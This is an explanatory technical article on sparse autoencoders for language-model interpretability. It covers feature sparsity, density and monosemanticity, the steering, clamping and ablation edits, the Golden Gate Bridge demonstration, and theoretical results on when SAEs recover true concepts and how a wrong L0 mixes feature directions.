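# Sparsity, monosemanticity and feature density as conditions for predictable edits with sparse autoencoders

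## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how is one of its features edited?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers usually label a feature after reading the passages on which it becomes active, with labels such as a famous bridge or errors in computer code. They also edit single features, by adding a feature's direction to the model's activity or subtracting it, to change what the model writes, and hope that the change will match the label. How often it does may depend on how sparse the dictionary is, whether each feature has one meaning, and how dense the features are. "Density" has three senses in this literature, and a dictionary can be dense in one sense and sparse in another.

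### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each layer, the model holds a vector for every token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. It equals the token's initial vector, or embedding, plus the outputs of every layer up to that point, as described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). An edit to the stream at one layer therefore carries through to all later layers.

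The individual numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model represents concepts as directions and has far more concepts than dimensions. That many directions cannot all be perpendicular, but in a space of thousands of dimensions they can be nearly so. A single neuron then helps represent many concepts.

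For large language models, this is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own, and that dictionary methods can recover readable features even where there is no superposition. A readable SAE feature is therefore weak evidence that the model itself stores a matching concept.

### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

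An SAE has two halves. The encoder measures how strongly each feature is present in an activation vector x, and the decoder adds the features back up into an approximation of x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = a + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training determines the encoder vector eᵢ, the offsets bᵢ and a, and the decoder direction dᵢ, which has length one. The number of features, M, is the width of the dictionary and is much larger than the number of dimensions in x. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used widths of 8 and 32 times the 4,096 dimensions of the model Llama-3.1-8B.

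The original recipe trains the network to minimise the following loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total activation, and the constant λ sets its weight. The training objective does not specify which concepts the features should represent. The decoder directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would reduce the penalty without making the code sparser. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, prevent this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

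The encoder vector eᵢ and the decoder vector dᵢ can point in different directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, take the decoder direction as the feature's representation, since an encoder vector that is good at detecting a signal may also reflect other things. This difference matters for editing because a label based on the texts that activate a feature describes what the encoder detects, whereas an edit changes the model's activations along the decoder direction. The loss doesn't guarantee that the model will use that direction as the label suggests.

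### What sets the number of active features

A dictionary's L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The loss above controls L0 only indirectly, through the L1 penalty. Gradient descent cannot minimize L0 directly because a count of active features has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, but the L1 penalty does provide a gradient. However, the L1 penalty also grows with the size of the activations. This causes shrinkage, meaning that the SAE systematically underestimates the activations of features that are clearly present.

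The TopK sparse autoencoders in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replace the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit: they keep the k largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. L0 is therefore k by construction. The loss is the reconstruction error, plus, in some versions, an auxiliary term to revive features that have stopped firing.

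A fixed k gives every token the same number of active features, however much or little there is to represent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so the number can vary by token. In one of the paper's dictionaries, the number of active features per token ranged from one to more than 80. After training there is no batch to select from, so the dictionary uses a single threshold, estimated from the smallest activations kept in training batches. He et al. also convert their TopK dictionaries to use a threshold. A threshold applies to each feature separately, whereas strict TopK can set a feature to zero merely because others are stronger on that token.

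JumpReLU has a learned threshold θᵢ for each feature. Inputs to the activation function above θᵢ pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain the advantage using a feature whose encoder signal is high when the feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. A ReLU lets the low positive values through as false positives. Lowering the offset bᵢ removes them but also reduces the activation whenever the feature is present, while a threshold removes them without that reduction. The training loss includes a penalty of λ times L0, the number of active features, and training uses a substitute derivative in a narrow window around each threshold to replace the missing gradient. Researchers who want a particular L0 have to try several values of λ.

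The largest open collections of SAEs use JumpReLU. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers Google's Gemma 2 models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Barez and colleagues, the plain L1 version now serves mainly as a baseline. They also warn that better reconstruction at a given L0 does not reliably improve performance in use, so the newer methods' lead on that measure is, by itself, little evidence that they are better for editing.

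### Three quantities that go by the name of density

One quantity is the fraction of features active on a token, L0 divided by the width. It describes a whole dictionary. Another is the firing frequency of a single feature, the share of tokens on which that feature is active, and this is what most papers mean by "feature density". The two are tied together. Write pᵢ for the firing frequency of feature i. On any one token the number of active features is a sum of ones and zeros, one for each feature. Averaging over tokens turns the count into L0 and each one-or-zero into pᵢ, so

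L0 = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M

Dividing both sides by M shows that the mean firing frequency is L0 / M, the same number as the fraction active.

In a dictionary of 16,384 features with an L0 of 82, the average feature fires on 82 / 16,384, or 0.5%, of tokens. With 65,536 features and the same L0, each token still activates 82 features on average, but the average feature fires a quarter as often, on 0.125% of tokens. L0 can also differ between dictionaries of the same width. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) used a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 features with an L0 of 173.

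| Dictionary | Width | L0 | Mean firing frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, narrow | 16,384 | 82 | 0.50% |
| Worked example, wide | 65,536 | 82 | 0.125% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B, layer 14 | 16,384 | 173 | 1.06% |
| Llama Scope, narrow | 32,768 | 50 | 0.15% |
| Llama Scope, wide | 131,072 | 50 | 0.038% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, smallest | 1,048,576 | under 300 | under 0.029% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | 33,554,432 | under 300 | under 0.0009% |

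For one of the Gemma 3 models, users can choose widths from 16,000 to a million and target L0 values from 10 to 150, according to the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*. The mean firing frequency varies almost a thousandfold across these options, from about 0.9% at the smallest width and highest L0 to 0.001% at the largest width and lowest L0.

The mean frequency can hide large differences between features. If the frequencies sum to 82, fewer than 820 features can be dense, which usually means firing on more than 10% of tokens, but any smaller number is possible. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 were dense, which is at most about 80. Even so, 80 dense features would make up at least 8 of the features active on an average token. Dead features never fire but still count towards the dictionary's width. In the largest Claude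 dictionary, about 65% of features were dead over a sample of ten million tokens, so the average frequency of those that did fire was nearly three times the figure in the table. Studies also define frequency differently. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) checks only whether a feature fires on the last token of each passage, which may give a different figure from a count over all tokens.

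Crowding is how close a feature's decoder direction is to the directions of other features. It is a geometric property and is not tied to L0 in the same way. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical directions. He et al. placed 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and the closest pair had a similarity of 0.09. With 131,072 directions, the closest pair had a similarity of 0.10. They then took 36 features related to wars, pandemics and similar disasters from three dictionaries for the same layer, and even the least similar pair had a similarity of 0.28.

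In a space of that size, crowding comes mainly from related features, whose directions partly overlap, rather than from the number of features. A wider dictionary at the same L0 has lower firing frequencies on average, but it can also be more crowded if its extra features represent finer distinctions within the same subjects. Duan therefore treats firing frequency and decoder geometry as separate predictors of an edit's side effects.

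### Adding, clamping and ablating

The simplest edit adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the residual stream:

x′ = x + α dᵢ

This is steering in the narrow sense. It doesn't use the encoder, and it makes the same change to the activations in every context, whether or not the feature was active.

Clamping fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value c. Jørgensen and Hansen set out the procedure, which they take from Templeton and colleagues, in three steps. First compute the reconstruction error, ε = x − x̂. Next replace fᵢ(x) with c and leave all other features as they are. Then decode the altered list and add ε back. Since the decoder is only a sum, every term except the one for feature i cancels, and the result is

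x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

A clamp therefore adds an amount whose size, and sometimes sign, depends on the context. With c set to 5, it amplifies the feature by 5 on a token where the feature was inactive and suppresses it by 3 on a token where its activation was 8. Duan chose plain addition to measure stability, which is how consistently the same edit changes the output in the same direction across contexts. Under a clamp, an unstable result could come from the clamp's arithmetic rather than from the feature.

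Ablation is the clamp with c = 0:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Ablating a feature does nothing where the feature is inactive, so it tests whether the model relies on the feature where it fires. Gao and colleagues ablate features one at a time to see how many of the model's output scores change. If shrinkage causes the SAE to underestimate fᵢ(x), the ablation subtracts too little and leaves some of the feature's contribution in the residual stream.

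Edit strengths from different papers can't be compared directly. Duan adds the direction with α = 1 at the last token only. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp the feature on all tokens, with c from 100 to 575. Templeton and colleagues give their values as multiples of the feature's largest activation on the SAE's training data.

### The reconstruction error

The cancellation in the clamp depends on adding ε back. Without it the model receives the edited reconstruction alone:

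x′ = x − ε + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Even a clamp that leaves the feature exactly where it was now alters the activation, by −ε, and does so on every token.

Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction disturbs the model considerably. The Claude dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure. When He and colleagues made one such replacement at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose by 0.162, and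 by 0.090 in the instruction-tuned version.

An experimenter who leaves out the reconstruction error should therefore compare the edited run with an unedited run that also uses the SAE's reconstruction. Otherwise, the damage done by the SAE would be mistaken for an effect of the feature. Adding the error back avoids this problem, but the error contains whatever the dictionary failed to capture, which may include part of the target concept. Ablating the feature does not remove that part, so any traces of the concept that remain do not prove that the feature's label was wrong.

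### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known edit of this kind was made to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the medium-sized production model of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published three SAEs for the residual stream at the model's middle layer. In the largest SAE, one feature's strongest activations were almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also activated on images of the bridge and on the opening sentence of the bridge's encyclopedia article in several languages, and more weakly on other landmarks. The features with the most similar decoder directions included ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco.

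The team clamped this feature to ten times its maximum activation at every token position and left the error term in place. The model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic later opened a version to the public as a research demonstration, which was online for 24 hours according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*.

The feature's natural activation lies between zero and its maximum, so c − fᵢ(x) lies between nine and ten times the maximum on every token. A clamp this strong is nearly a constant addition, and it avoids the sign flips that are a problem with moderate clamps. But it also pushes the feature far outside the range it reaches on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results typically required such values. They suspect this is because they moved one feature alone, when related features would normally be active together. Most of their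 experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and the strength needed varied from feature to feature. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token endlessly.

Other edits from the same work also had the effects their labels suggested. Clamping a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum led the model to mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. Clamping a feature for errors in code to a large negative value on a faulty program led the model to predict the output the program would have given without the fault.

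These demonstrations are striking, but the team chose the features for their straightforward interpretations and did not rigorously compare the edits with other ways of steering. SAE edits performed worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. Jørgensen and Hansen have since used labelled data to choose and name the features, and tuned the steering strength for each one. This brought SAE edits close to the benchmark's fine-tuning baseline, but they still performed worse than plain prompting.

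## Why would sparse features with one meaning make an edit predictable?

If an activation is a sum of a few concept directions, then adding more of one direction should give the model an activation much like those it produces when that concept is strongly present in ordinary text. Researchers can then predict the effect of the edit from the model's behaviour on such text. This argument for editing single features relies on sparsity, single meanings and low crowding at different steps, and it can fail at each of them.

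### What "predictable" requires

An edit is predictable if it meets four requirements: it causes the change its label suggests, its effect is stable across contexts, it changes little else, and a larger dose has a larger effect, at least over a useful range. The dose is the multiple α of the direction that the edit adds. An edit can meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, it may shift the output the same way every time, but not in the way its label suggests.

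Duan turns stability and collateral change into numbers. For each context i, let Δℓᵢ be the change that the edit makes to the model's logits, which are its raw scores for every possible next token, and let m be the average of these changes over all contexts. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the individual changes and m:

S = averageᵢ cos(Δℓᵢ, m)

A score of 1 means the edit shifts the logits in the same direction every time. Duan screens features with a version of the score that ignores the sign of each cosine. That version is too lenient for finding reliable edits, since a feature that promotes a topic in most contexts and suppresses it in the rest can still score well.

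Duan measures collateral change by counting the features at a later layer whose activations change by more than 0.05, then dividing that count by the size of the logit change. Without the division, an edit to a feature with almost no effect would seem precise. The count includes features that should change, such as later features for bridges after an edit to a bridge feature, so it measures how widely an edit spreads, not how much of the spread is unwanted.

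### The premises of the argument

The expectation that an edit will meet these requirements depends on five premises.

1. Activations are sums of a few concept directions. If the model stores a concept in some other way, for example along a curve, adding one direction captures only part of it.
2. The SAE recovers those directions. If it misses, part of every dose goes somewhere else.
3. Each feature stands for one concept. If it stands for several, the edit adds all of them, including in contexts where only one makes sense.
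4. The feature's direction overlaps little with other directions. If it overlaps a lot, neighbouring features rise along with it.
5. Later layers respond in a regular way. If they don't, even a perfectly recovered direction has effects that change with the context.

For editing, a feature has one meaning if its decoder direction matches a single concept. A label based on the texts that activate the feature is not enough to establish this.

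*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes a feature, in a dictionary of about 4,000, that responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. A dictionary of 131,072 features for the same model has a separate feature for each. Adding that feature's direction from the smaller dictionary would presumably push the model towards all three subjects at once.

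### The first-order estimate

Calculus gives a rough forecast of what an edit does to any later feature. Let uⱼ(x) be the activation of a later feature j, viewed as a function of the residual stream x at the layer of the edit. The gradient ∇uⱼ(x) is the vector of uⱼ's rates of change along each dimension of x. Moving a distance α along the edited direction dᵢ changes uⱼ by

uⱼ(x + α dᵢ) − uⱼ(x) = α ∇uⱼ(x) · dᵢ + ½ α² dᵢᵀ H dᵢ + …

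where H holds the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. For a small α, the first term dominates:

Δuⱼ ≈ α ∇uⱼ(x) · dᵢ

The change in a later feature or logit is therefore about the dose times the dot product of its gradient and the edited direction. This approximation covers all four requirements. The intended change occurs if the dot product is large for the outputs that match the label. The change is stable if the dot product stays similar from one x to the next, and collateral change is small if the dot product is near zero for everything else. Doubling the dose doubles the effect. Duan uses this approximation only to motivate the choice of predictors and relies on experiments to show which of them work.

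Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, positive or negative. If we assume for simplicity that each feature's gradient is its own direction, with length one, then a dose of 50 along one feature's direction raises that feature by 50 and moves a feature with a random direction by about 1. A feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.4 with the edited feature's direction rises by 20.

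A large dictionary doesn't change this picture much if its directions are random. Among 16,384 of them, about 65 would move by more than 3, and the largest shift would be a little over 4. Many small shifts also leave activations unchanged, because a feature well below its threshold stays at zero. A shift of 20 is far more likely to switch a neighbour on. A cosine of 0.4 is not extreme, given the overlaps that He and colleagues found among related features. At a lower dose, the neighbour still moves 40% as far as the target, but it may stay below its threshold if the dose is small enough.

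The estimate fails at large doses for several reasons. It uses the gradient at the starting point and neglects a second-order term that grows with the square of the dose. It can also fail abruptly at thresholds. A feature that is switched off has a gradient of zero, so the estimated change is zero at any dose, yet a large enough dose can switch the feature on. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it. Once α dᵢ is much larger than x, the rescaled vector is close to dᵢ whatever the exact dose, and a further increase mainly weakens the influence of the rest of the context. Clamps at ten times a feature's maximum, like the one behind the Golden Gate demonstration, may well lie outside the range where the estimate holds.

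### When does an SAE find the concepts?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse an idealised case with known concepts. Each concept is active independently with the same small probability, and the activation is the weighted sum of the active concepts' directions. No two concept directions have a positive dot product. The SAE uses a ReLU, has no offsets, shares its weights between encoder and decoder, and has at least as many features as there are concepts. They prove that, as the probability approaches zero, a dictionary whose directions equal the concept directions reaches the lowest possible reconstruction loss, and its feature activations equal the true strengths of the concepts.

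Extreme sparsity helps because an activation almost never contains more than one concept. The feature that matches the concept activates at full strength. Every other feature receives a signal of zero or less, which the ReLU sets to zero.

When several concepts are active together, they interfere. In one of the paper's examples, three concepts share two dimensions. Concept A has one axis to itself, while B and C point in opposite directions along the other. With true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, B and C nearly cancel, and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Ablating B's feature would subtract 0.2, but removing the concept requires subtracting 1.0. No encoder could recover the true strengths from this activation alone, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same vector. In another example, three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0 for true strengths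 of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The analysis has no L1 penalty, so neither error comes from one.

Language models are far from meeting these conditions. Common L0 values of 50 to 170 suggest that dozens of concepts are active on each token, and concepts in text do not occur independently. The condition on dot products is also strict, because in d dimensions at most 2d directions can have pairwise dot products of zero or less. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream could therefore hold no more than 4,608 such concepts, which fits poorly with the idea that models have far more concepts than dimensions. Cui and colleagues note that a TopK rule or a threshold may tolerate some positive overlap, because it can discard weak signals that a plain ReLU would let through.

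A low reconstruction loss does not prove recovery either. Without a sparsity constraint, a ReLU dictionary that contains every coordinate axis and its opposite rebuilds any activation perfectly, whatever the concepts are. Adding a sparsity constraint does not guarantee recovery. In a test on synthetic data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random concept directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (the last train nested dictionaries of several sizes) explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one setting. The test was severe, with 32 concepts per dimension, but it shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss almost all the concepts.

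Other theorems don't require extreme sparsity. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that noisy data can still determine some or all of the original directions when the learner assumes too large a dictionary. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that suitable data determine the features even when the features outnumber the dimensions and their number is unknown.

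Peng and colleagues give the most hopeful result for ordinary SAEs. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K concept directions, and that these directions are distinct enough for the activation to determine which concepts are present. If all combinations of K concepts occur, with sufficiently varied strengths, then every other exact dictionary sometimes uses at least K active features, and any smaller one sometimes uses at least 2K. Their main theorem, the recovery principle, is that an SAE too narrow to hold every concept still recovers the most common ones. With m features, it recovers any concept whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all concepts outside the m most common.

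This drops the requirement that the SAE be as wide as the number of concepts, but it adds three others. The limit on active features has to match K, the SAE's loss has to be within a constant factor of the best possible loss, and any two concepts have to occur separately often enough. The theorem does not give a usable value for its constant, so a researcher can't use it to determine which features of a particular SAE to trust.

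If features are not arbitrary products of dictionary size, those in a small dictionary should reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In dictionaries of 4,096 features, 72.6% of directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. This is good evidence that the features are not arbitrary. However, a match required a cosine of only 0.7 or more, which is loose for edits. If a decoder direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the true concept, a dose of 50 adds 35 along the concept and about 36 at right angles to it.

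### How many active features leave the code unique?

Suppose that the SAE has found the right directions. It still has to work out which of them make up a given activation, and with more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations give the same vector. Sparsity can single one out. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review a bound due to Donoho and Elad. Let μ be the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. If an activation has an exact code with fewer than

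(1 + 1/μ) / 2

terms, then every other exact code has more terms.

The proof starts with two different codes that give the same activation. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of directions equal to zero. But any group of fewer than 1 + 1/μ directions is linearly independent, because the cosines between one direction and all the others add up to less than 1, too little for the others to cancel it. The two codes together must therefore use at least 1 + 1/μ directions, so they can't both use fewer than half that number.

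With μ = 0.1 the bound is 5.5, so it guarantees uniqueness for codes of up to 5 terms. With μ = 0.4 it covers only a single term. For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the smallest possible μ is about 0.019, which would extend the guarantee to only 26 terms. The Gemma Scope dictionary of that width has an L0 of 173, so the guarantee would not apply even if its directions were spaced as well as possible.

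Despite these figures, codes with a typical L0 may still be unique, because the bound is sufficient but not necessary. It depends only on the closest pair of directions, so two near-duplicates can remove the guarantee for the whole dictionary. For random directions in n dimensions, any n of them are linearly independent with probability 1, and a code is then unique with up to n/2 terms. In 2,304 dimensions that is 1,152 terms, far above the usual L0. But this higher limit applies to exact sums, and an SAE always leaves some reconstruction error. Even if two nearly parallel directions are linearly independent, a small error is enough to swap one for the other.

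In practice, performance seems to decline gradually past the threshold. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) trained SAEs on data built from ten known concepts with a μ of 0.31 between them, which puts the threshold at about 2.1 active terms. Below it, the learned directions had an average cosine of 0.82 to 0.94 with the true ones. At about 5 active terms, the average was 0.56, compared with 0.33 before training. The SAEs had to learn the dictionary in this experiment, which is harder than finding the code when the dictionary is known.

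*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) replaces the worst-case bound with a condition on the features that fire. For the features active on any two inputs, the length of a weighted sum of their directions should stay close to the length of the weight vector, which rules out near-duplicates among them. When this condition holds, reconstruction error is low, and the features occur in varied enough combinations, separate training runs arrive at nearly the same directions and codes.

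Standard SAEs fall well short of that. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the small language model Pythia-160M with different random seeds, each with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time. When they paired up the features of two runs, the paired directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. Only 40% of the features active in either run were active in both, or roughly 23 of each run's 40. The researchers suspect that the encoder, a single matrix multiplication followed by a cut-off, is too simple to find the best code. A multi-step encoder brought near-perfect agreement on one kind of synthetic data but made agreement worse on Pythia-160M.

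If codes are unstable, clamping or ablating a feature could change the model's activations at the same token by quite different amounts with two equally good SAEs, though plain addition would be unaffected.

### The price of single meanings

Sparsity and single meanings are both desirable in a dictionary, but they can compete. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) studies the L0, the reconstruction error, and a measure of polysemanticity that is zero when every feature lines up with one concept. Its most general theorem says that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the best achievable error at a given L0, or the best achievable L0 at a given error. The theorem holds without any assumptions about the data, but only because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and it doesn't show that the error or L0 must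 rise.

To find its size, they assume that concepts are either on or off and that their directions are at right angles. For an SAE whose features each have one meaning, the following then holds:

L0 + reconstruction error = average number of concepts present

If 60 concepts are present on an average token, the L0 is 40, and each missing concept adds 1 to the error, then an SAE with one concept per feature has an error of 20. An SAE can get a lower error only by letting one feature stand for several concepts, because a feature that adds two concepts counts once toward the L0, while two separate features would count twice.

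Whether such a merger lowers the SAE's error depends on how often the concepts occur together. Suppose an SAE has two features for three concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge, San Francisco and a third concept that one feature already covers. The other feature can represent the bridge alone or the bridge and the city together. In the toy model, the merged feature gives the lower error exactly when the bridge appears with the city more often than without it. The texts that activate this feature most would all mention the bridge, and a reader might well label it "Golden Gate Bridge", but an edit that uses it would also add San Francisco.

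Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on 20 synthetic concepts in six dimensions, where the concepts can't all be at right angles. Penalising mixed features again led to a higher L0 or a larger error. They conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising L0 or error requires different training data, not a better architecture. Real concepts vary in strength and overlap, so the exact formula will not carry over to language models, but training probably still favours merging concepts that often appear together.

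A wider dictionary removes only part of that incentive. It has room for separate features, but when the limit on active features is tight, one merged feature still counts less towards it than several separate ones. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle avoids this conflict by assuming that the SAE may activate as many features as there are concepts present, but nobody knows that number for a language model.

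## How many features should be active on each token?

Most researchers who train SAEs choose L0 freely, based on how much reconstruction error they will accept, and haven't tried to find out how many concepts are present on a typical token. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that each dictionary has a correct L0, and that setting L0 even slightly lower changes the features' directions. This would also change what an edit adds to the model.

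### The curve that made L0 look like a free choice

Researchers who introduce a new kind of SAE usually train it at several values of L0 and plot reconstruction error against L0. The error falls as L0 rises, because a sum of more directions can match an activation more closely. They consider one SAE better than another if it has lower error at the same L0. They also treat all reasonably small values of L0 as equally valid, and choose among them by how much error they will accept in exchange for sparsity.

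*The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post that accompanied the paper, describes the idea behind this reading, which is that a lower L0 should make fewer features fire but leave the directions in the dictionary unchanged. If that were true, L0 would hardly matter for steering, because plain addition uses only a feature's direction, regardless of which tokens it fires on.

### Toy models with a known answer

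Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first tested the idea on artificial activations. They chose perpendicular concept directions and decided how often each concept occurs and which concepts tend to occur together. Each activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, scaled by varying strengths. The true L0 is the average number of concepts present per activation.

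The smallest model has five concepts in 20 dimensions. Each is present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. Concept 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. The researchers then trained one with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average L0. They started it from the correct dictionary, so that a bad starting point could not explain any errors. Training moved it away from that dictionary, mixing some of concept 0 into the features for concepts 1 to 4 but not mixing those four with one another.

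When the correlations were reversed, the same four features acquired a negative amount of concept 0, and without any correlation the features didn't mix concepts. The mixing grew as L0 fell below 2, and below 1.7 the features barely resembled the concepts. Negative mixing could be common in language models, because most subjects rarely appear alongside most others. The paper gives the example of a French poetry feature that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter.

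A larger model had 50 concepts in 100 dimensions, with frequencies from 34.5% down to 5%, a random pattern of positive and negative correlations, and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with 50 features and an L0 of 11 learned every concept exactly. When the L0 was 5, every feature was a mixture of concepts, and the features for the most common concepts were the worst. When it was 18, some features were mixtures, but many were still correct.

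SAEs make errors for different reasons when L0 is too low and when it is too high. *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a related post, uses 20 concepts with a true L0 of about 5. At an L0 of 4, the SAE had no separate feature for the concept that correlated with all the others, and mixed it into their features. At 6, some features were slightly wrong, and at 8 most were badly wrong, but the errors did not follow that systematic pattern. When an SAE can activate more features than there are concepts present, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly, and training may settle on any of them.

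Damage from an L0 that is too low is also harder to undo. In the 50-concept model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually moved L0 to the correct value of 11 during training. An SAE that started at 20 ended with the correct features, while one that started at 2 still had many wrong features.

### Why the loss favours mixtures

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE in the 50-concept model had a mean squared error of 2.73. The researchers also built an SAE from the 50 true directions, and at the same L0 its error was 4.88. This correct SAE had a higher error than the trained one at every L0 below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where the trained features had almost no relation to the concepts. A researcher who compared the two on the usual plot of error against L0 would therefore reject the correct SAE.

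As in Mencattini and colleagues' toy model, a mixture lowers the error because one active feature can recover part of a concept that the limit on active features would otherwise leave out. The first theorem in *Sparse but Wrong* covers the simplest case, two concepts at right angles and an SAE that can activate one feature at a time. In its example, the first concept occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with the second on another 40%, always at strength 1. With one feature per concept, the SAE loses the second concept whenever both are present, so the average error is 0.4. If the first feature's direction is instead 0.83 of the first concept and 0.55 of the second, the error falls to about 0.15. The error is zero with a different mixture, in which one feature represents the first concept alone and the other represents the two concepts together.

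The second theorem extends this to any number of concepts and shows that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Let vᵢ and vⱼ be the directions of two concepts, with strengths sᵢ and sⱼ, and suppose that on some inputs both are present but the limit allows only feature i to fire. The correct dictionary then has an error of sⱼ² from the missing concept. Now tilt feature i slightly towards concept j, so that its direction is vᵢ + εvⱼ, rescaled to length one. The error on these inputs becomes

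(sⱼ − ε sᵢ)² / (1 + ε²) ≈ sⱼ² − 2ε sᵢ sⱼ

The tilt also adds error on inputs where concept j is absent or has its own feature active, but this added error grows only with ε². With strengths of 1 and ε = 0.1, the error falls from 1 to 0.80 where the limit cuts off concept j, and rises from 0 to 0.01 where concept j is absent. For a small enough tilt, the reduction in error always exceeds the added error. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the correct dictionary, which explains why the SAE with an L0 of 1.8 didn't stay where it started.

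The theorem does not explain the negative mixtures. Strengths are never negative, so the formula favours a positive tilt for any two concepts that sometimes occur together, even if they do so less often than chance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the sign to the correlation, which fits their experiments but doesn't follow from the formula. The sign probably depends on the decoder's offset, which the theorem leaves out. An offset can add the average missing amount of concept j to every reconstruction. Feature i then lowers the error by adding some of concept j if more of it than average is missing when feature i fires, and by subtracting some if less than average is missing.

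### What a mixed direction does to an edit

Suppose a feature's direction is 0.9 of the concept "bridge" plus 0.44 of the concept "San Francisco", with the two concepts at right angles. Its length is about one (0.9² + 0.44² ≈ 1), as a decoder direction's should be. Steering with a strength of 10 adds 9 units of "bridge" and 4.4 units of "San Francisco". Ablating the feature where its activation is 10 removes the same amounts. Steering with a lower strength doesn't make the edit more specific, because it still adds about half as much "San Francisco" as "bridge".

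The label may not show this. If the encoder has the same mixture, a text about San Francisco that doesn't mention a bridge produces about half the signal of a text about a bridge, and the SAE's threshold may remove that weaker signal.

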